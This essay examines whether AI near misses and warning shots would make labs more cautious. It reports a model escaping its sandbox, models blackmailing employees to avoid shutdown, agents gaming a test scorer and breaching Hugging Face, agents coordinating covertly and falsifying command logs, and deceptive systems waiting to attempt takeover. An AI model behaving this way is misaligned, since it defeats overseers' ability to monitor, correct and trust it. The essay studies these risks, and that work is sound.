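# Would near misses make AI labs more cautious?

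## The claim that small failures will teach caution

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused none, or far less than it could have. Airlines and hospitals collect reports of near misses, hoping to learn from them without suffering serious harm. Many people who think about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) expect their field to learn in much the same way. They expect AI systems to fail visibly and on a limited scale before any of them can cause a catastrophe, meaning harm from which society could not readily recover, such as a lasting loss of human control over AI. They also expect these limited failures to persuade sceptical developers to take more care.

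If limited failures reliably make developers careful, nobody has to win the argument about AI risk beforehand. But if such failures mostly have no effect, or if the first revealing failure is itself catastrophic, companies and governments have to act on forecasts and arguments that many of them find unconvincing.

AI labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general AI models. Many of their models now work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by using software tools. An agent asked to speed up a program may edit files, run tests and search the web for hours before a person checks its work. Labs try to limit harm through safeguards such as monitoring a model, isolating it from the internet or delaying its release. The large labs have also published safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's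 Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out which dangerous abilities or findings require which safeguards. The companies write and revise these policies themselves.

### What counts as a warning shot

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small episode that fits the definition of a near miss well. OpenAI was testing a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model's task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but it followed the contest's instructions, which told entrants to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. To do so it had to get out of its sandbox, a closed computing environment, and after about an hour it found a weakness that let it out. The model published a useful training trick, which other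 contestants promptly copied, but something much worse could have got out the same way.

A warning shot is an AI failure short of catastrophe that reveals a larger danger in time to act on it. The leading candidate so far is the July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. A near miss counts as a warning shot only if someone notices it, and warning shots can also include failures that do real damage before people stop them.

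A harmless laboratory demonstration is neither a near miss nor a small failure. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an experiment in which researchers told Claude, the company's model, that it was going to be shut down. Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button, and models from the other major developers often did the same. Critics of such experiments object that the researchers build a trap and then act surprised when the model walks into it. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers will recognise only in retrospect. That seems a fair reply scientifically, but a sceptic can still dismiss a staged event more easily than a real one.

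The other extreme is a disaster with many deaths, such as a pandemic that someone starts with a pathogen built with an AI model's help. Amodei worries most about this kind of misuse. Such a disaster might well change minds, but the hope is that something much less harmful will change them first.

Writers on the subject disagree about what counts as a warning shot. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, proposed a strict test in 2020. An event would qualify only if it changed the minds of more than half of the relevant people, in government, AI research and elsewhere, who were sceptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI at the time. One early reply noted that COVID-19 would probably fail the equivalent test for pandemics. The glossary of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines a warning shot more vaguely, as an AI emergency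 that makes the world much more aware of the risks. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards catastrophe as the likely result of present AI development.

Both definitions count an event as a warning shot only if it changes minds, so the claim that warning shots change minds is true by definition and is not evidence of how labs behave. It is better to define the term by what the event revealed, and to ask separately whether anyone heeded it. Kokotajlo's figure is still useful for the second question, as a measure of how thoroughly a warning worked.

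Kokotajlo also distinguished between weak and strong warning shots, in an online argument later in 2020 about whether future AI systems would be so similar that they would all fail together. A strong warning shot is a failed attempt by an AI system to take over the world. A weak one is anything less, such as an AI assistant telling its user that it cannot operate a scheduling tool when it can, or an AI system in charge of a company embezzling money. Kokotajlo expected weak warning shots to happen and to increase caution only moderately. He thought strong ones would increase it greatly but doubted that they would happen, because a system able to make a serious attempt would probably also be able to tell that it should wait.

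Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Kokotajlo. Shah thought that weak warning shots would greatly increase caution, at least where people were not already very cautious, and he saw little reason to focus on failed takeovers. He also counted problems that researchers catch during training, provided they could create a consensus among experts. One of his examples was a learning program that steered a boat in a racing game in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by unintended means instead of doing the task. Kokotajlo had assumed that someone would have to die, or millions of dollars be lost, before people would take notice. Both men expected minor failures, but they disagreed, mostly about how much people would change in response.

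### The optimists' case

Shah had made the fuller argument a year earlier, as a doctoral student at Berkeley, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He gave an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against humanity, even if the people already worried about the long-term future did nothing more. According to AI Impacts' *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, his main reason for optimism was that he expected developers to fix problems as they came up.

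The argument is that AI abilities grow gradually, so systems capable of moderate harm will exist before systems capable of extinction. Those earlier systems will fail in ways that people survive. Researchers will then study the failures and, in Shah's words, "not just hack around it and fix it and redeploy it". He added that several people would disagree with that last step. Shah thought that any route to extinction would almost certainly involve deception, and he would have been very surprised if no AI system had first deceived someone in a smaller matter. On this view, people who found a system deliberately hiding information from them would investigate.

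As evidence that researchers fix the causes of failures, he cited the history of fairness in machine learning. After someone noticed that AI systems treated groups of people unfairly, much research followed. He conceded that companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, but he thought this was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example shows that research followed the discovery of a fault in this case, but it gives no reason to think that a lab would hold back a profitable product while the research went on.

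Shah acknowledged that the argument depends on how quickly AI improves. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at about 70%, though he had little confidence in that number. He also said that historical case studies and analyses of how AI researchers behave could change his mind about how the field would handle its problems.

Shah now leads work at Google DeepMind on the alignment and safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he still expected that "we will see many of the problems in advance" and do something about them. But he acknowledged that at some point AI systems go from too weak to take over to strong enough, and a system that knows where that point lies might do nothing suspicious before reaching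 it. Safety methods that developers test on the weaker systems therefore have to keep working on the stronger ones. Shah thinks researchers can study the underlying difficulties beforehand, such as how to supervise a system whose reasoning people struggle to follow. The good behaviour of current models does not reassure him much, because he thinks they have not yet posed the problems that worried him. He also told his host, Rob Wiblin, that he expects ability to rise smoothly from one model to the next, but that a model's tendency to misbehave can shift a good deal between versions, because small changes late in training can have big effects on it.

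OpenAI has adopted a similar argument as company policy. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it says it once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, which is why OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It calls this practice iterative deployment, and holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Experience had pushed OpenAI toward this view. About two years after opening its models to outside developers in June 2020, it reported that deployment had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have, and that the misuse often took different forms from those its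 staff had feared most. If experts are that poor at predicting how a system will fail, there is a good case for observing its failures on a small scale.

OpenAI's most recent example is the model that escaped to GitHub. The company had given a limited group of its own staff monitored access to the model, and saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it. Then it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity, so it restored limited access.

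This example supports the optimists about as well as any single case could. A modest failure led one company, OpenAI, to pause and make repairs that went beyond the single fault. But OpenAI chose the test of its own repairs and graded the result. It also already believed in learning this way, so no sceptic had to be persuaded. It published the account in the same month as the Hugging Face breach.

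In an essay published on 26 January 2026, Amodei says there is a decent chance that much more significant government action to constrain AI companies will eventually be warranted. He thinks this depends on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today", and on knowing enough about the danger to write rules that would address it. Until then he favours laws that require labs to disclose their safety practices and the problems they find, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. He thinks disclosure would bring any such evidence to light, and that truly strong evidence should lead to equally strong rules. He would wait because regulation imposes costs on companies that doubt the risk, some of which may turn out to be right, and because rules made too early can provoke a backlash. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’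 humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

He does not apply the same condition to his own company, writing that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to bear significant costs. He also does not promise that the evidence will arrive. But waiting for it before imposing strong rules is a good policy only if it arrives in time, so he is committed to much of what Shah and OpenAI assert outright.

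### Six premises

Put together, the argument needs six things to be true.

1. A revealing failure comes first. Some AI system fails in a way that exposes the larger danger while there is still time to do something about it.
2. People read the failure as a warning. They might instead take the limited damage as proof that the safeguards work, or put the event down to a quirk of one product.
3. Sceptics change their minds. A warning that impresses only those who were already worried adds little. Shah's version leans on this premise less than the others do, because an engineer who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense will still want to repair an agent that deletes customers' files.
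4. The lab acts on causes. The alternative is a narrow fix, a repair that stops one observed failure from recurring and leaves its general cause in place. Shah himself told Wiblin that the tools for reacting to problems after release mostly leave the model unchanged and work through filters around it, and that filters will not solve everything.
5. Competition does not reverse the action. Here the optimists part ways. Shah argued in 2019 that extinction would be as bad for the winner of a race as for the loser, so that developers would not race ahead with no thought for safety. Amodei expects the commercial race to make it ever harder to concentrate on the risk of AI systems acting on their own, and sees legislation as the only solution.
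6. The change lasts. A lab that tightens its safety framework after a failure can loosen it again. Shah noted to 80,000 Hours that later versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced much of the original language of commitment with something weaker, a change he approved of because research keeps altering what the best safeguards are.

The argument needs all six premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be only about a quarter. That figure is too low for two reasons. The premises are not independent, since a failure shocking enough to convince sceptics is also more likely to produce lasting change. Minor failures may also happen often, so labs that ignore a warning one year may heed a similar one the next. The argument still fails, however,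 if the first premise is false.

Pessimists dispute nearly every step of this argument. They say an AI system that could do great harm, and could judge its own chances, would have reason to behave well until it was likely to succeed. The failures people see will then come from weaker systems, each failure a little worse than the last, and the public and the labs will get used to them. Some failures will increase demand for AI, because the obvious answer to an AI-driven cyberattack is an AI-driven defence. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that governments would learn the right lesson even from a large disaster, given how they responded to COVID-19. Amodei rejects the claim that disaster is inevitable, but grants that training probably contains a vast number of hidden traps, "some of which may only be evident when it is too late". Barnett and Scher therefore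 think governments should now build the technical and legal means to halt AI development, before there is any agreement that a halt is necessary.

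## Whether a revealing failure would come before a catastrophic one

An AI failure can serve as a warning only if the system is strong enough to do something frightening but weak or foolish enough for people to stop it. Optimists expect AI systems to stay in this range for a long time and make many mistakes there. Pessimists think the range is narrow and that a system within it would have good reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it.

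### The narrow-window argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the pessimists' case in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that harm does not grow in proportion to ability. An AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human did not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Abilities could therefore rise steadily for years while the power to do irreversible damage stayed close to zero and then rose sharply. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems might never do anything unambiguously alarming while they are "still dumb enough to be passively safe".

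That is plausible for taking over the world, but many other harms can be small or large. A system too weak to defeat humanity can still break into one company or steal a modest sum. So anyone making the argument also has to explain why a system with harmful aims would pass up these smaller crimes. The usual explanation is that they aren't worth the risk. If people noticed, they would retrain the system or shut it down, and it would lose whatever it could have gained later from a stronger position.

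The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that the window for a revealing failure could be short or missing, even if AI improves gradually overall. A system has to understand its situation and plan ahead to recognise that money or computing power would help it reach its goals. Much the same understanding would let it foresee how people respond to systems they catch seeking power. The inclination to seek power and the understanding needed to hide it might therefore arrive almost together.

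Yudkowsky and Soares think an early disaster may happen, but that any disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a much less capable system, and so may teach the wrong lesson. They imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. The labs might reply that the real danger was misuse, and that they must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. Or they might say that the terrorist got past the model's restrictions only because the model was too stupid to notice, so the solution is to build a smarter one.

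This makes the argument harder to test, because if early failures are always of the wrong kind, no number of them would count against it.

### Whether similar systems would all wait

One AI system might wait for years before acting, but if there are many systems, some seem likely to act sooner. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave a reason to doubt this in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* in December 2020. He expected advanced AI systems to be very similar, and perhaps to share nearly all their weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. He also thought organisations would copy one another's methods even when those methods had known safety problems. If developers failed to notice that the first advanced system was deceiving them, most of the others would probably be deceiving them too, and for similar ends.

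Hubinger could see how a warning might arise if AI systems differed more from one another. A deceptive system that was unsure of its strength might act anyway, because a rival with different goals could act first or because its developers were about to replace it. Both motives would be weaker if the systems were similar, since the rival and the replacement would want much the same thing as the system itself. The systems could then all wait for the best moment and act together, which would make the damage much harder to undo.

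His claim covers only deception that survives training. He agreed that developers would presumably catch a model that could not hide its deception, and would not release it. But he was reluctant to call that a warning shot, and compared it to studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory without Chernobyl ever having happened.

In a reply under the post, Rohin Shah disagreed with nearly every step of the argument. He expected developers to adapt models to different tasks with different data, which could give the models different goals. He pointed out that people are very similar to one another and still fail to coordinate, and that even identical systems can come into conflict if each has goals about its own situation. He saw no reason why a system able to deceive should also be good at hiding it. He thought Hubinger was assuming that AI systems as a group would suddenly go from barely deceiving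 anyone to carrying out a flawless joint plan.

Daniel Kokotajlo answered that no jump was necessary. He separated three skills: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether one is able to take over. All three could improve gradually. But if AI systems became good at deception and self-assessment before they were able to take over, the first attempt would probably succeed, because no system would try until it was ready.

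The dispute depends largely on the order in which these skills arrive, and nobody in the exchange had much evidence about that. Shah reasonably asked why a deceptive system would save its deception for a takeover when it could, for example, talk a chief executive into handing over a company's money. Kokotajlo replied that the executive would retaliate or have the system shut down, though he conceded that a system with a short-term goal might not care. Shah thought the same reasoning would prove that no human ever deceives another.

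Shah also estimated how likely AI systems were to deliberately cause different levels of harm. He assumed that progress would be gradual and that the problem would still be unsolved when systems capable of each harm were doing a significant amount of work. He gave 95% to minor damage, mostly to trust and reputation, 90% to acts comparable to crimes such as embezzlement, 60% to major damage that would be huge news, and 20% to a failed attempt to take over the world. He gave the last figure mostly because he was reluctant to rule anything out. So even Shah, the more optimistic of the two men, thought people were unlikely to get the most persuasive kind of warning.

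### Overconfident systems act first

Even if the typical system judged its own chances well, one in a group of a thousand could judge them badly. Suppose a takeover requires a strength of 100 on some scale, and a thousand systems each have a strength of 70. Each system acts only if it estimates its own strength at 100 or more. The estimates are right on average, but their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

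A system acts only if it overestimates its strength by at least three standard deviations, which happens about once in 740 cases. The chance that at least one of the thousand systems acts is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)^1000, or about 74%. Any system that acts will fail, because its real strength is only 70.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

- With ten systems instead of a thousand, the chance of a premature attempt is a little over 1%.
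- If the thousand systems are copies that all make the same error, they count as one system, and the chance falls to 1 in 740. Similarity can therefore prevent a warning even if the systems never coordinate.
- If the typical error is 5 points instead of 10, the chance for a thousand independent systems is about one in a million. A system that insists on a wide margin of safety before it acts has a similar effect.

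There are reasons to expect AI systems to badly misjudge their chances of a takeover and to make many independent attempts. Their abilities are uneven, so a system might be very good at finding software flaws but poor at predicting how a government would respond to an attack. It also could not rehearse a takeover without risking discovery, which makes its chances unusually hard to estimate. Developers replace their models often, and a system's successor may not share its goals. A system that waited could lose its chance to achieve those goals, so it might act even when it knew the odds were bad.

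The speed of progress also matters. In the example, the systems stay at 70 long enough for one of them to blunder. If each generation were much stronger than the last, few systems would spend any time at the level where an attempt is tempting but bound to fail. In 2020, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, argued much as Shah had that gradual progress would give people time to notice the danger. He added that they "presumably or hopefully won't plough ahead" with systems that keep failing.

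A similar effect in auctions is the winner's curse, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Likewise, the first AI system to act is likely to be one that badly overrated itself. If poor judgement goes along with poor skill, its attempt will look clumsy and be easy to dismiss. But it shouldn't reassure people much, because the failure of the worst judge among a thousand systems is weak evidence of how the best one would do.

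### Why failures might become rarer

Carlsmith accepts much of the optimists' case. Weaker systems are easier to correct and worse at predicting when someone will correct them, so he thinks it plausible that people will catch fairly weak systems lying, breaking out of closed environments or gaining unauthorized access. He would prefer this to happen early, when the systems are easier to control and researchers have more time to work out what went wrong.

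The failures that would teach people most require more advanced systems. Carlsmith worries most about a system that behaves well during tests while planning to seek power after release. A system can't do that unless it understands what it is and can tell a test from real use. Carlsmith does not count false statements by GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator from 2020, as a warning of this kind.

Carlsmith expects warning shots to become rarer as systems grow more capable, whether or not developers have solved the underlying problem. If a developer penalises a model for lying and no longer catches it lying, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to tell only the lies that nobody detects. The developer sees the same thing in both cases. People might even conclude that earlier models lied because they were less intelligent, and that better models had outgrown it. Carlsmith compares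 the early cases to the lies of children, which adults spot easily, but practice at spotting those does not prepare anyone to catch an adult much cleverer than themselves.

He allows that people may also get better at detection. But even then he doubts that warnings would be enough, because some developers would estimate the risk as lower than others do or accept more of it for profit. He compares this to climate change, a problem that is still growing even though the greenhouse effect was first calculated in 1896.

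### What the events of 2026 settle

The July breach of Hugging Face lasted for days but did no major damage. Serious and visible failures, including an unmistakable loss of control, can therefore come before catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that it would not be news when AI systems next tried a little harder to escape, but this escape did make the news.

The breach is a poor test of the argument about waiting, however, because the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity test and would have gained nothing by waiting. It was also not the kind of warning to which Shah had given only a 20% chance, since no system attempted a takeover. It does support Hubinger's expectation that similar systems would cooperate easily. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and work together, although they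 did so conspicuously and did not wait.

July was not an isolated case. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* includes a timeline of related incidents, including one in which the UK AI Security Institute found that agents in its own cybersecurity tests had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets, in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, an organisation running thousands of such tests should expect many more failures unless it improves its safeguards.

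People may not hear about a revealing failure, though. According to 80,000 Hours, Hugging Face shut out the last of the agents on 13 July, but OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July, after other agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems. Earlier incidents took longer to emerge. In May and June, OpenAI agents made roughly 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki, which they used to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Independent researchers made this public on 4 September. Moody (2026) pointed out in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI had apparently known for months. Some of the same researchers then revealed a May attack on RubyGems, a software service, which Willison (2026) called a bombshell. OpenAI confirmed the attack but said that the agents involved had carried out only "benign tasks".

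A company can learn from a failure that stays inside it, but its competitors and the government cannot. In July, even OpenAI could learn nothing from the attack while it was unaware that the attack had happened.

Forecasts from before the breach are of limited help too, partly because they often address a different question. In December 2025 a prediction market, *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, stood at 18%. But it would resolve yes only if a single event made several major labs sharply change direction and put substantially more effort into alignment. A trader who was certain that a serious failure was coming could still have bet no because they expected the labs not to change course.

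### Whether July was the last clear warning

Ajeya Cotra studies loss of control at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and was one of three outside investigators of the breach. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on 28 August 2026, she doubted whether people would get "another warning shot" in time. She soon expanded the passage and narrowed the claim, doubting only that people would get "such a clear warning shot". The narrower claim could be true even if many more failures happened, because none of them might be as easy to understand.

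Cotra gave her reasons at more length on 1 September, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. She thinks the July agents were in an unusual middle ground, capable enough to run a long and difficult operation but seemingly completely uninterested in hiding it from people. She thinks later agents will probably pay more attention to people, because companies may include more human judgement in training or because the agents will get better at taking humans into account.

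The next serious failure might also stay within one company. Cotra describes agents that secretly keep themselves running on a lab's computers, use its computing power and corrupt the training data of future models. They could do all this without attacking an outsider who would notice and complain. In August she expected the most advanced agents to be able to set up such a hidden operation by the end of February 2027, but she did not say they certainly would.

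Her last reason is that future failures may be harder to investigate. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had run one command while making the record show another. They could tell partly because the agents hadn't altered their written reasoning, which sometimes mentioned the plan to fake a command. Future agents might tamper with the records more thoroughly. If models stop reasoning in English, investigators may have to ask another AI system what happened, with no independent way to check its answer.

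Some people who share Cotra's alarm still disagree with her. In *Alone again*, a personal essay that appeared soon after the investigators' report, the writer found the details terrifying but would "probably bet that we will get more warning shots". Scott Alexander had taken a similar view in July, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. He thought people's habit of reacting once a problem appears would provide "a few extra chances along the way", but that a real superintelligence would try to prevent any suitable warning.

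Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, rejects the description of the agents as having intentions. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering practices that could have prevented the breach. If she is right, similar failures should keep happening wherever companies neglect those practices, and there is less reason to expect agents to start hiding what they do. Even so, Cotra's worry about evidence would remain. Better isolation would stop the break-outs that outsiders notice, but it might do much less to stop agents from misusing access that a lab gave them deliberately.

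The incidents revealed in September are weaker evidence against Cotra than they first appear. The attacks on the wiki and RubyGems became public after she wrote, but they happened before July. They show that outsiders can uncover old failures, and that such failures can stay hidden for months even when the agents do little to hide them.

Cotra's original worry, that there might be no further warning of any kind, looks too pessimistic. Labs run enormous numbers of agents with varying skill, and some already misbehave in ways that people notice. Her narrower claim is more plausible, and it depends on whether detection improves faster than concealment. Labs have started to look harder. After the breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had intruded on real companies. But the outside investigation of OpenAI was done by three people with six days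 of supervised access, and they didn't discover the efforts to manipulate records until the second-to-last day.

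## Why a near miss can make people feel safer

Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) uses figures from New York's John F. Kennedy International Airport to show that people can take a near miss "either as proof of success or as evidence of systemic vulnerability". During one month, monitoring equipment there recorded 148,883 interactions between aircraft on the ground. In eight of them the aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision, but no aircraft collided on the taxiways. A manager could cite these records as proof that the airport is very safe, while a safety engineer could point to eight narrow escapes in a month.

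People who hope that AI failures will make labs careful are assuming that developers will react like the engineer. Experiments suggest that people often react like the manager instead.

### How much a harmless outcome should reassure

We can check both reactions with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. Suppose a system is equally likely to be robust or fragile, and occasionally has a precursor, an event that could lead to disaster. Fragile systems have more precursors and are less likely to survive each one.

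| | If the system is robust | If the system is fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a precursor in a given year | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that a precursor ends harmlessly | 99% | 50% |
| Chance of a harmless precursor in a given year | 0.99% | 10% |

An engineer learns that a precursor happened this year and did no harm. If she considers only how likely each kind of system was to survive it, 99% for a robust system and 50% for a fragile one, her belief that the system is robust rises from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.50), or about 66%. But a precursor is also twenty times as likely to happen in a fragile system. If she counts that too, the chance of a harmless precursor is 0.99% in a robust system and 10% in a fragile one, and her belief in robustness falls to 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.10), or about 9%.

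The two answers call for different decisions. Before the event, she would have put the chance of a disaster in any given year at about 5%. If she counts only the harmless outcome, her estimate for the next year falls to 3.4%, but the full calculation raises it to 9.1%.

Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes reasonable. A house's strength doesn't affect whether a hurricane hits it, so an owner whose house survives one is right to trust it more. Given the survival chances in the table, a near miss should raise confidence in a system whenever fragile systems have precursors less than about twice as often as robust ones. An AI agent's escape from a closed test environment is different from a hurricane, because it results from the model and safeguards that the engineers are trying to judge.

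The example also leaves out the possibility, which engineers often have in mind, that a system has frequent precursors but survives nearly all of them. Suppose such a "noisy but safe" system has precursors in 20% of years and survives 99% of them. If the engineer initially thinks robust, fragile and noisy-but-safe systems are equally likely, a harmless precursor leaves her 64% sure that hers is noisy but safe and 32% sure that it is fragile. She then estimates the chance of disaster in the next year at about 3.4%, almost exactly what it was before the event.

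A calm reaction to a near miss can be reasonable if there is good reason to believe the system tolerates such events. Surviving one is weak evidence of that, so somebody has to find out why it did no harm and whether the same thing would protect the system next time.

### What the experiments found

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when luck determined the result. Psychologists call this outcome bias. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested for it by asking students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure.

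Participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and rated the manager who failed significantly differently from both. Both the NASA participants and the students did this, so working in a field where near misses matter did not prevent the bias. An organisation that judges its managers this way gives them little reason to change a risky practice until it causes a failure.

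Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses affect people's own choices. In one experiment, they showed all participants data about failures and gave some an extra paragraph describing near misses. In another task, students ran a vehicle's daily operations, consulted estimates of wheel damage and received payoffs for their results. Participants who knew about a near miss chose the riskier option more often than those who did not.

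Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The engineer in the example, by contrast, did revise an estimate of the danger. Dillon and Tinsley suggested that a feeling of risk comes from associations in memory, while a calculated probability comes from following rules. If that is right, giving people accurate statistics may not be enough to make them careful. A lab's staff could agree on the probability of a serious failure and still take more chances after a near miss.

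However, people do not always take a near miss as good news. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) compared two ways of interpreting one. People underestimated later dangers and took fewer precautions when they saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but the effect reversed and they took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise during hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and it held among people with different levels of real expertise.

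Dillon's *Close encounters*, a later account of this research, calls a near miss resilient if people take it as a sign of strength and vulnerable if they take it as a sign of weakness. The labels describe people's interpretations, so the same event can be both. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, one resident may conclude that the city is safe from hurricanes, and another that only luck saved it.

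Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, investigated why the interpretations lead to different choices. Participants faced a hurricane threat after learning about an earlier near miss that had done no harm, one with conspicuous bad effects, or neither. Those who learned about the harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than either of the other groups. Since one of those groups had no information about a near miss, this means that learning about the harmless one made people less careful than they would otherwise have been.

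The harmless near miss also made participants more optimistic in general, which helped explain why they took fewer precautions. Their general willingness to take risks did not change, so it does not seem to be why they became less careful.

### How well the effect holds up

These experiments all come from one small group of collaborators and mostly used hypothetical situations. Evidence from other researchers is more mixed.

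*On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near‐misses* describes two wheel-of-fortune experiments, with 51 and 104 participants. When the wheel stopped close to a large penalty, people rated themselves as luckier, although they had won and lost nothing. When it stopped close to the jackpot, they felt less lucky. This supports the idea that people can find a narrow escape encouraging. But feeling lucky is different from believing that a system is safe, and a gambler can do little to improve the odds on a fair wheel.

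A survey of agricultural science students in Ireland, *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, suggests the opposite. The 106 students who had had a close call in the past year, about a quarter of the sample, tended to see farm work as more dangerous than other students did. Among them, the share who reported a higher perception of risk ranged from 78.3% for livestock to 90.6% for general risks to themselves. Among the 58 students who had suffered a severe injury, the share was 98.3% for every type of risk.

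This survey is weaker evidence against the experiments than it looks. A student who shrugged off a narrow escape might not remember it as a close call, so those who reported one would tend to be students who had already taken it as a warning. Students who do more dangerous work may also have more close calls and correctly see more danger. Still, the result suggests that a person who was nearly crushed by a bull may react very differently from one who reads about a storm that missed.

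Dillon also cites research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina left their homes before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation had only a minor effect on their decisions about whether to leave. These people had experienced a false alarm after taking precautions, which is different from escaping harm without taking any. But the study is evidence against the idea that people become complacent whenever an expected disaster doesn't happen.

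There is therefore fairly good evidence that a harmless near miss can reduce caution when people learn about it from a description. The evidence is weaker for events that frightened the people involved. Most people at an AI lab will learn of an agent's misbehaviour from a report, so in this respect they are more like the participants in the experiments than the farm students.

### Normalisation of deviance

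The experiments mostly examined reactions to a single piece of news, but organisations often see the same kind of near miss repeatedly. Suppose the system in the first Bayesian example, which can only be robust or fragile, has a harmless precursor every year for five years. An engineer who counts only the outcomes grows more confident each year and is about 97% sure by the end that the system is robust. Under the full calculation, the chance that it is robust is about 1 in 100,000.

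Real organisations can make a similar mistake. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes NASA's loss of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 partly to the normalisation of deviance. This is a process in which an organisation comes to accept a known departure from its safety rules because nothing bad has followed.

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, expected any hot gas to touch the rings.

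The first warnings came before any shuttle had flown. In a 1977 test, the joint opened slightly under pressure, although the designers had expected it to close. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster programme, disagreed. In a January 1978 memo, the Marshall engineers warned that hot gas could leak and cause "catastrophic failure". They received no response, and a year later sent a second memo calling Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable".

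The shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, was a near miss. Inspectors found that hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into one of the main O-rings. They never found worse damage to a main ring in that type of joint on any recovered booster. But nobody reported the damage at the top-level review before the next flight or entered it in Marshall's system for tracking problems.

As more damage appeared, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they considered acceptable. In December 1982 Marshall formally recognised that it could not rely on the second ring as a backup, yet the shuttle kept flying. Management never recommended redesigning the joint, or grounding the shuttle until engineers had solved the problem. By the time of the accident the shuttle had launched 24 times without a disaster. The commission thought NASA and Thiokol had taken growing risks apparently "because they got away with it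 the last time".

Vaughan argues that the evidence looked much less alarming to the engineers at the time than it does in retrospect. She does not think they were reckless or hid the problem. Sometimes a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, which persuaded them that they had understood and fixed the cause. When something went beyond the limits they had come to accept, the circumstances were often so unusual that the engineers did not expect them to recur. Eventually the damage became so common that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

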